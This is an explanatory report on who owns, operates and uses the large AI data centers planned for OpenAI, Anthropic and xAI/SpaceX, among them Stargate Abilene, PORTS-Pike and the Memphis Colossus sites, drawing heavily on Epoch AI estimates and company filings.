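# Frontier AI labs and self-directed data centers: who owns, runs and can see into Stargate, Colossus and Anthropic's sites

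## What makes up a data center and which parts a lab can control

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computer chips for training and running AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, use hundreds of thousands of these chips. Three of these labs, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of his rocket company SpaceX), started out by renting computing capacity, or "compute".

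Since 2024, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all moved toward large sites designed around one lab's needs. OpenAI's sites are called Stargate and xAI's are called Colossus, while Anthropic has a program called Anthropic Direct. A lab may lease a building for years without owning any of it, and the chips inside may belong to yet another company. News reports tend to call these sites the labs' own data centers, but "self-directed site" is a safer term because it covers any data center planned around one lab, whoever owns it.

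### Layers and roles

The bottom layer of a data center is land and power. A large site usually needs a grid connection with a substation, and many sites also have gas turbines or rows of diesel generators for backup. The next layer is the building and its hardware, which includes equipment to cool the chips, the servers that hold them, and a network that joins the servers into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The layer above the hardware is cluster administration. Somebody has to install software on the servers, issue accounts, deal with failed machines and run the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips.

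The top layer is the workload, or what the chips compute. A lab trains new models, runs research experiments and answers users' requests (inference). The mix differs between labs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development and, by its own estimate, less than a third on serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

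Five roles go with these layers:

- The site owner holds the land and buildings.
- The site operator keeps the building, power and cooling running.
- The chip owner holds title to the processors and servers.
- The cluster operator administers the servers, the network and the scheduler.
- The user decides what the chips compute.

One company can fill all five roles, or several can divide them. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI cautions that the company that owns the chips at a site may not own or operate the building.

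Most of the cost of a data center is in the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and network and $12 billion is for land, building and utility works. A company that owns only the land and the shell therefore owns about a third of the site by cost, though it may still control physical access and the power supply.

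The cluster operator is the hardest of the five to identify from public records. Epoch AI's database of 96 sites lists a chip owner for 86 of them and a user for 71, with varying confidence, but it has no field for who administers the servers. A lab can operate a cluster without owning any hardware. Under a "bare metal" contract, the provider rents out whole servers, and the customer installs and controls the software on them. The provider may still collect telemetry (automatic measurements such as power draw, temperature and network traffic), but it doesn't run the jobs.

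### How to measure a site

Companies usually state the size of a site in megawatts or gigawatts, which can refer to either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electric power for the computing equipment alone, while total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI calculated that, at a site with recent Nvidia servers at full load, a server draws 1.53 watts for each watt its AI chips draw. Network switches and management machines add 14 percent to that, and cooling and other building loads add a further 40 percent, bringing the total to about 2.44 watts. The chips therefore account for roughly 41 percent of the site's power. All the computing equipment together accounts for about 71 percent, so a "one-gigawatt data center" might have a gigawatt of IT power or only about 0.7.

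Power is a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and Epoch AI uses this conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

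An H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, or over 650,000 H100-equivalents. The unit compares chips by their specified peak speeds, but how much useful work a chip does depends on the job. The Abilene site has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of IT power.

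### Four arrangements

The ways a lab can get compute can be ranked by how many of the five roles the lab takes on. Contracts vary, so the table shows the usual division of roles.

| Arrangement | Site owner and site operator | Chip owner | Cluster operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | The lab, among other customers |
| Dedicated campus run by a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, or partly the lab | The lab, alone or nearly so |
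| Leased building, servers administered by the lab | Landlord or developer | The lab, or a company that leases chips to it | The lab | The lab |
| Full ownership | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |

With on-demand cloud, the lab's jobs run in buildings that also serve other customers, and the lab is little more than a user. The cloud company may itself be renting the capacity. Microsoft rents some of its AI capacity from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly build or rent out AI compute, and then rents it to its own customers. A lab can have even less control than a user when another company sells access to its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and runs the chips that serve those customers, and OpenAI probably cannot switch those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this extra capacity at up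 to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

On a dedicated campus, the cloud company owns the site and the chips but reserves them for one lab. The best-known example is Project Rainier, for which Amazon built a campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, with Anthropic as the only or main user. Anthropic no longer shares the building with unrelated customers, but it still relies on Amazon for the site, the engineering and the chips.

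The phrase "own data center" causes the most confusion at the third rung. Anthropic Direct is an example. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's share-sale prospectus that partners secure the real estate and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, adds that Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later, and that the first such facility began running in 2026. Anthropic leases these chips directly instead of buying a cloud service, so someone other than the lab may still own them. OpenAI also leases its largest sites. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported one such deal in August.

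xAI has come closest to full ownership. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Outside investors and developers nonetheless co-own some of its data centers. An owner can also turn landlord. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts. The same building is then the top of the ladder for one lab and a rented campus for another.

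A lab can also be on several rungs at once. In November 2026, OpenAI was still adding neocloud capacity, even though the Abilene site was running and it had signed far larger leases. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI had a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of AMD chips. Labs can do some of the cluster operator's work before they reach the third rung. Forlini describes software that Anthropic uses to decide which of its jobs run on which chips across the clouds it rents from.

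### Where the labs started, and why an outside owner might matter

In early 2024 all three labs rented computing capacity and had little control over the data centers they used. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud. At the end of 2023 its whole fleet had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity, or some 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Abilene alone has now. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. xAI's suppliers included Oracle, which it continued to use through at least 2024.

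Each lab thus depended on an outside company that could, in principle, notice an unusual use of the chips, ask what it was for and withdraw service if the answer was unsatisfactory. This would matter most if executives or employees used the lab's most capable systems for their own ends. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, and that they could put their own needs first. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, under which either side can cancel the agreement for Anthropic's use of SpaceX's clusters. But these are commercial risks, and a supplier that can estimate a rival's demand for chips is not necessarily looking for misuse or able to recognize it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, which gives them good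 reasons to keep the service running.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, the labs' move toward self-directed sites had not reduced the big cloud companies' share of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the biggest builders of data centers) owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Cloud partners own "virtually all" of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

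These shares depend in part on how Epoch AI assigns ownership. If a lab rents compute from a cloud company, it counts as the cloud company's, no matter how long the contract or how exclusive the use. All of Google's custom chips count as Google's, and all of Amazon's count as Amazon's. Epoch AI (2026) plans to revisit the rule on custom chips because the chip company Broadcom intends to sell Google's TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. The series also ends nine months before Anthropic began signing contracts for Anthropic Direct, around the end of September 2026, so the 71 percent would not reflect any later shift toward the labs.

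Using chips is separate from owning them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of chip use for five labs, based mainly on power capacity, company filings and Epoch AI's own study of large sites. It lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who mainly owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
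| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. SpaceXAI was the only one of the three labs that owned its hardware, and it had the least available to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Even with the Google and Meta labs included, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and many other uses.

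Newer figures for the labs are mostly in dollars and gigawatts. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.6 billion the quarter before and $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. For comparison, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

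OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with perhaps 1.4, according to an OpenAI memo for the Anthropic figure. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic will own little of the capacity it adds. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

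## OpenAI's Stargate sites: from joint venture to long leases

OpenAI's Stargate program grew out of a change in its relationship with Microsoft. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so new compute had to come from Microsoft or pass through it. The first plan for the Abilene site followed that rule. According to Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, the site's owners would lease it to Oracle, Oracle would lease servers to Microsoft, and Microsoft would provide them to OpenAI. Microsoft turned the lease down, and OpenAI found another backer in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company.

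OpenAI and Microsoft then loosened their contract in steps. In January 2025 they replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get new capacity from another provider only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies loosened the contract again in April 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent and wrote that the companies were increasingly developing AI separately.

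Microsoft is still a large supplier to OpenAI, but it no longer gets the first chance to provide the new computing capacity OpenAI needs. OpenAI has since signed its largest lease with another company.

### From a company to an umbrella name

President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion joint venture. Its first investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. As announced, Stargate appeared to be a single company that would raise money, build data centers and own them.

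The partners incorporated Stargate in 2025, but according to press reports that Siegler collected that year, the new company had put no money into Abilene, the flagship site. Other companies had financed the buildings, and Oracle had signed the lease. Later sites have their own developers and contracts.

By 2026 "Stargate" had become an umbrella name for most of the large sites planned for OpenAI. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven in the United States, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned total facility power. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* places an eighth site, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, under Stargate, but OpenAI announced its lease there without using the name. The label generally indicates that OpenAI will use a site, but not who owns it.

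### Who holds what at Abilene

Abilene is the oldest Stargate site and the only one of the eight known to be running. Lancium, a Texas company that develops campuses with large power supplies, originally prepared the land for cryptocurrency mining. xAI had a deal with Oracle to use the site but withdrew in 2024 because Musk thought construction was too slow, and it built Colossus in Memphis instead.

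Crusoe, a data center developer, built the eight buildings. According to the reports Siegler quotes, Crusoe and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own the site and raised $15 billion in debt and equity for it. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and fill it with about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at a cost of some $40 billion. OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle.

The $40 billion is nearly twice what Epoch AI's usual rate implies. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and network at Abilene would cost about $21 billion. The reported price may have been too high, or the order may have covered more equipment than the site now holds.

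Press accounts also differ on who "owns and operates" Abilene, partly because they use "the site" to mean different things. O'Brien calls it OpenAI's project and says Crusoe is building it for OpenAI and Oracle. One report quoted by Siegler lists Crusoe and Blue Owl as the owners, and another adds a third part-owner, the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure. The two reports are compatible if all three companies hold shares, but neither separates the land from the buildings, so it is unclear whether Lancium kept the land.

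It is less clear who runs the Abilene site from day to day. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes Oracle as the chip owner "rather than the facility operator". The operator is probably Crusoe, but this is an inference, and the owners could have hired another firm to manage the power and cooling.

It is also uncertain who operates the cluster at Abilene. On an investor call in September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle said that the company had "delivered" six buildings "to the customer". Press reports describe Oracle as leasing computing power or renting out chips. Any of these phrases could equally describe a cloud service that Oracle administers or a bare-metal contract, so OpenAI might only use the cluster or might also operate it.

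### Abilene's growth and the expansion that went to Microsoft

Each of the eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which tracks the construction through satellite images, state filings and company statements, reports that the first building became fully operational in September 2025 and the second in December. Two more were fully operational by about May 2026. Oracle's September statement covered six buildings and 618 megawatts.

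The figure of 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100-equivalents includes the last two buildings, for which Oracle gave no date. Epoch AI estimated that they would start up in early November, because in March 2026 Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had about seven months before it probably started up. That is a reasonable guess, but about a quarter of the stated capacity depends on it.

The buildings draw mainly on the regional grid, which includes power from nearby wind farms. The site also has a 350-megawatt gas plant. Oracle has called the plant a backup, but in April Epoch AI described the supply as a mix of grid power and on-site gas.

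In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. Sachin Katti, then its head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered the expansion but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that OpenAI had more than half a dozen other sites under development in the United States.

Microsoft, which had declined to be the middleman at Abilene, took over the expansion within weeks. Crusoe, also OpenAI's developer there, is building Microsoft two more "AI factory" buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to the OpenAI campus. The episode also shows how little OpenAI's plans bind a developer, since Crusoe found another customer for the expansion when one lost interest.

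### The other US sites

Epoch AI's April survey is the best starting point for the rest of the program, but some of its entries are out of date. Epoch AI updated its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* in July and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* in September. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026) covers the two sites of SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. It is an AI-generated summary of the company's November filing for a share sale.

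| Site | Developer | Site operator | Chip owner | Planned power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Not named | Oracle | 1.4 GW IT | July 2026: under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Not named | Oracle | 2.2 GW total | September 2026: under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Not named | Oracle | 1.3 GW total | April 2026: foundation work |
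| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Not named | Oracle | 1.4 GW total | April 2026: foundation work |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | Accounts conflict | 0.75 GW IT (1.2 GW total) | November 2026: under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, with Foxconn | Not named | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW total | April 2026: some land cleared |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | Not named | 8 GW IT | November 2026: leased, not yet under construction |

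Where no operator is named, the developer may well run the building, as data center developers often do. The information on who owns the chips at the Oracle and Lordstown sites comes from 2025 announcements, made before most of the construction, and the owners could still change.

Schedules have slipped at some sites. Vantage had promised to hand over the first Shackelford building in late 2026, but a Texas construction filing now gives February 2027. Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing the equipment, so it expects computing to start there in August 2027. At Milam County, filings indicated that the first building would be finished by October 2026, but SB Energy still had no data center in operation when it filed in November, though it expected its first rent before the end of the year.

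Unlike the other Stargate sites, Lordstown is mainly a factory, where SoftBank and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn make AI servers and data center equipment. The town has banned further data centers, and Epoch AI found no large-scale data center construction there in April.

The conflicting accounts of who owns Milam County's chips matter more, because they may reflect a change in how OpenAI gets its compute. Epoch AI, relying on announcements from 2025, wrote that SoftBank would own the hardware. SB Energy later said that it supplies everything up to and including the racks, and that "customers provide servers and semiconductors". Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, which reprints the company's description of itself, lists OpenAI as the customer at Milam County. If both accounts are right, SoftBank would have to buy the chips and lease them to OpenAI. Otherwise the plan changed, and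 OpenAI has to obtain the chips itself.

OpenAI also has more say over the building at Milam County than it seems to have at Abilene. In January 2026 it chose SB Energy to build and operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank on the deal, described a partnership that combines "OpenAI's first-party data center design" with SB Energy's construction and power business. OpenAI designs the data center, and SB Energy builds it and keeps it as the landlord.

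### Did OpenAI retreat from owning data centers?

In 2026 the trade press began to describe OpenAI as giving up on building its own data centers. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES ran headlines in February about Stargate delays pushing OpenAI toward other cloud suppliers, and in March about a shift from building to leasing. In June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the Ohio talks as completing a "pivot from building to renting compute". The small trade site Compute Forecast linked the exit of OpenAI's data center chief to the same change in *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*.

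OpenAI's public statements are narrower. Katti spoke of moving capacity from Abilene elsewhere and said nothing about ownership. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Ohio lease in August, it stressed that it would pay only as finished capacity became available, out of revenue and money raised from investors. This is a practical reason to lease, because somebody else has to finance construction.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives a blunter explanation: many frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support, so they can't secure such sites alone. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, since it sells the chips and has guaranteed part of the Ohio lease, but OpenAI's accounts are consistent with it. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had no debt and capital spending of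 just $46 million a quarter. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, a quarter's spending would buy a little over one megawatt of data center.

OpenAI may have dropped an ambition to build and own data centers, but there is little sign that it gave up ownership of any site. Other companies already held the buildings and chips at Abilene in 2025, and Epoch AI's list of seven sites includes none where OpenAI was due to own the hardware.

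OpenAI signed leases directly with a developer at Milam County and later in Ohio, without Oracle as an intermediary. These leases give it more control than it has at Abilene. It also continued to rent ordinary cloud capacity, as in the TensorWave deal, which gives it less control than it has at Abilene. Describing the change in its contracts as a move "from building to renting" is therefore incomplete.

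*OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uday Ruddarraju took over OpenAI's compute and data center units in October 2026 from Katti, who stayed as an adviser. Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at xAI, the lab with the most experience of owning its sites. His appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI wants to do more than buy cloud services.

### PORTS-Pike: eight gigawatts on a 20-year lease

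The Ohio agreement is roughly as large as all the earlier US Stargate sites together. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had secured about 8 gigawatts of IT power, nearly ten times Abilene's capacity, at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County. Some reports instead give 10 gigawatts, which is the power generation planned for the campus. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that the deal consists of 17 separate leases. OpenAI wants the capacity for its products and for training frontier models.

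SB Energy is to build, own and run the data center, with OpenAI as the tenant for 20 years. OpenAI gave these terms in its announcement, as did Nvidia (2026) in its joint release with SB Energy. The campus covers private land and part of a former uranium enrichment plant that belongs to the federal government, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has described the data center as standing on leased land. SB Energy can therefore own the data center without owning all the land under it.

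The power supply will have other owners. SB Energy said in its prospectus, quoted by Latitude Media (2026), that it did not expect to own or operate the gas plants. Latitude Media reports that a different SoftBank affiliate is developing them and that the federal government is to own them. About 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation is planned. The utility AEP Ohio is planning about 50 miles of new high-voltage line to serve the campus, and SB Energy is to pay for it.

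None of this exists yet. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, largely on existing power lines, and construction would continue through 2032. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains why the later phases are harder. The first gas plant, of up to about 2 gigawatts, needs a state certificate, and its developer hopes to begin construction in early 2027. The new power line also needs state approval. SB Energy applied to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers for a permit in May 2026, according to a notice on the Federal Permitting Dashboard. In July, the Ohio environmental agency found a related water filing incomplete and asked for more information.

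SB Energy is also new to the business. It began as a renewable energy developer in 2019, turned to AI data centers only in 2025 and does not yet have one in operation. The company warned in its prospectus that it could give no assurance that it would finish its projects on schedule "or at all". OpenAI has a firm claim on a very large site, but SB Energy has yet to build it.

### Who will own the chips in Ohio, and who will run them?

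The companies have not publicly said who will own the chips at PORTS-Pike. OpenAI has said only that it would use the capacity and that the site would exclusively host Nvidia equipment, which doesn't necessarily make Nvidia the owner.

The most likely owner of the chips is either OpenAI or a financing company that buys them and leases them to OpenAI. SB Energy, the landlord, leaves servers and chips to its customers, so it probably won't own them. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, which suggests it will sell them, though the buyer could be a company that leases them out. Before the parties signed, Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) relayed that OpenAI "would control the equipment", which it could do whether it bought or leased the chips. OpenAI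 spends so little on equipment today that a lease from a financing company seems at least as plausible as a purchase.

Whoever owns the computing equipment will own most of the campus by cost. SB Energy estimates that its contracted data centers will cost about $173 billion to build for 8.8 gigawatts of IT power, or roughly $20 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia appears to base its revenue figure on the first 4.25 gigawatts, which implies $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt for a single generation of equipment. The landlord's share is therefore about a third of the total cost, close to Epoch AI's general estimate. That share will fall each time the chips are replaced, which Nvidia expects to happen several times over the 20 years.

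There is better evidence about who will administer the cluster. Nvidia wrote that OpenAI "will build and operate a world-class AI factory" at the campus, and "AI factory" is its term for a data center together with the computing equipment inside. SB Energy also "operates" the site, but it seems to be responsible for the building, power and cooling, which would leave OpenAI to run the servers and assign the jobs. Nvidia will supply infrastructure software along with the chips, and its staff are working with OpenAI on design, testing and commissioning. The joint release says only that OpenAI will "utilize the capacity". OpenAI will probably operate the cluster, but the companies have not published the technical terms that would prove it.

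### OpenAI's roles at each kind of site

At Abilene and the other sites where Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI is the user. It may also administer some or all of the servers, but this is unclear from public accounts. Oracle is the intermediary between OpenAI and the owners of the buildings.

OpenAI's position at the SB Energy sites is stronger. It is the direct tenant at Milam County and PORTS-Pike, contributes to the design, and will probably run the cluster. It may also have to buy or lease the chips. SB Energy owns and operates the buildings, so both sites would be on the third rung of the ladder, a leased building with servers that the lab administers.

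When OpenAI rents cloud capacity from Microsoft or a neocloud, it is again the user, and it has other roles only if the contract gives it control of the servers.

OpenAI is not known to own or operate the building at any of these sites. It comes closest through its landlord SB Energy, in which OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed in January 2026 to invest $500 million. OpenAI also holds warrants (rights to buy more shares) reportedly worth $5.5 billion.

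## xAI's Memphis clusters: a lab that owns its sites and rents them out

After xAI withdrew from Abilene in 2024, it acted as its own developer. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and filled it with servers. This site was named Colossus and is now often called Colossus 1. Colossus 2 followed elsewhere in Memphis in 2025, and xAI then bought a building across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

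SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and now controls its sites. SpaceX's AI business, which trains the Grok models, fills more of the five roles at these sites than OpenAI does at any site. Since May 2026 SpaceX has also been a landlord, with Anthropic as its biggest tenant.

### How the sites grew

xAI built quickly. It had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 running in 122 days and the first cluster at Colossus 2 in 91, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center on empty land. The comparison is generous to xAI, which started with existing buildings. The 91 days also can't cover the whole job at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the first working cluster to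 October, nearly eight months later. Even eight months is fast for a site of this size.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has since quadrupled in size:

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

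The June figures were still Epoch AI's estimate in August. By that estimate, Colossus 2 is slightly larger than the whole Abilene site. The figures may be a little high, because Epoch AI's checks suggest that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900.

Colossus 1 is much smaller, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. At Epoch AI's standard rate, it would have cost about $11 billion. Together the two sites have roughly 1.25 gigawatts. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in its second-quarter results, up from 0.4 a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX counts the power rating of every installed chip, running or not, so the two totals are reasonably close. Its claim to have built the first gigawatt-scale training cluster is less precise, because the gigawatt in its June filing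 was the total for both sites.

Southaven is harder to measure. Musk said at the end of 2025 that the new building would bring xAI's training compute to almost 2 gigawatts, and Mississippi's governor put the planned investment there at more than $20 billion. Epoch AI counts three buildings at Colossus 2 without giving their addresses, and the third had only half a roof in June 2026. Adding Colossus 1 to its projection for Colossus 2 in early 2027 gives a little over 1.8 gigawatts, which is close enough to Musk's figure to suggest that the projection already includes Southaven.

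SpaceX also generates much of its own electricity. xAI installed gas turbines at a power plant site across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and connected large batteries to Colossus 2. The turbines have caused a long local dispute, but they let xAI start operating without waiting for a full grid connection.

### What the sites cost, and how the merger helped to pay for them

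Epoch AI calculates its cost figures from a standard rate per gigawatt, so they would miss any savings xAI made. SpaceX says it built Colossus 2 for much less than the industry norm. An early draft of its IPO filing put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual cost, but SpaceX removed the number before publication. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* uses the deleted figure to calculate that Anthropic's rent could cover the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month.

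That calculation almost certainly leaves out the chips. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the first two clusters would have cost about $1.2 billion in total, yet SpaceX reported AI capital spending of $12.7 billion for 2025 and $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The deleted figure makes more sense as the cost of the buildings, power and cooling, for which Epoch AI assumes $12 million per megawatt. If SpaceX did build them for $2.7 million per megawatt, Epoch AI's total for Colossus 2 could be up to $9 billion too high.

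xAI could not have paid for this out of its own earnings. Its business, including the social network X, which it had acquired in March 2025, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. In the same year SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, and its related services had an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The merger put both on the same balance sheet. In March 2026, SpaceX took out an unsecured $20 billion loan and used it to repay debts of xAI and X, including notes with 12.5 percent interest. It then expected about $74 billion from its share sale and named AI computing first among the uses for the money.

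The merger did not bring in an independent owner. Musk controlled both companies before it, and he controls the combined company now.

### Who owns the chips and who runs them

Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as the owner of the chips at Colossus 2. Forlini also wrote that SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips Anthropic rents. Both are probably right about who controls the chips, but legal title seems more divided.

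In 2025, press reports described a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that would borrow money, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. SpaceX's share-sale filings confirm a similar arrangement. The news site SpaceWar reports that SpaceX disclosed a compute lease with payments of about $20.2 billion to Valor, a firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board. If this is an ordinary lease, Valor's vehicle owns those chips and SpaceX uses them.

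SpaceX's accounts also include $9.1 billion of "other financings", part of which comes from failed sale-leasebacks of AI equipment. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. Accountants treat the sale as failed if the seller keeps so much control that the buyer never really obtains the equipment. The seller then keeps the equipment on its books and records the money as a loan, even if the buyer holds legal title. SpaceX can therefore list some chips as its own in its accounts when another company legally owns them.

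These arrangements could cover a large part of the hardware. At Epoch AI's usual rate, the servers and network at Colossus 2 cost about $25 billion. SpaceX has not published which chips belong to whom, so the share it owns outright is unknown. Who owns the chips matters little from day to day, since a leasing company does not normally decide what its chips compute. Valor also has a direct tie to SpaceX, because its head sits on SpaceX's board.

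It is clearer who operates the sites, since SpaceX says that it operates both. When it trains Grok, it is also the cluster operator and the user. But its accounts include costs for public cloud services and hosting in other companies' facilities, so not all of its AI work runs in Memphis.

It is less clear who administers the servers that Anthropic rents. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", and they cover storage and networking as well as chips. This suggests that SpaceX runs at least part of the system. But companies also sell bare-metal servers as cloud services, and Anthropic has its own software for distributing work across its suppliers, so either company could be running the scheduler on Anthropic's part of the clusters.

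### Anthropic becomes the main tenant

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1. It soon also took some of Colossus 2. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, the capacity was mainly for serving Claude subscribers, and SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus 2.

By June the contracts covered about 325,000 chips, 220,000 of them at Colossus 1. The remaining 105,000 or so is close to the size of the first cluster at Colossus 2, so Anthropic had probably rented the equivalent of that whole cluster.

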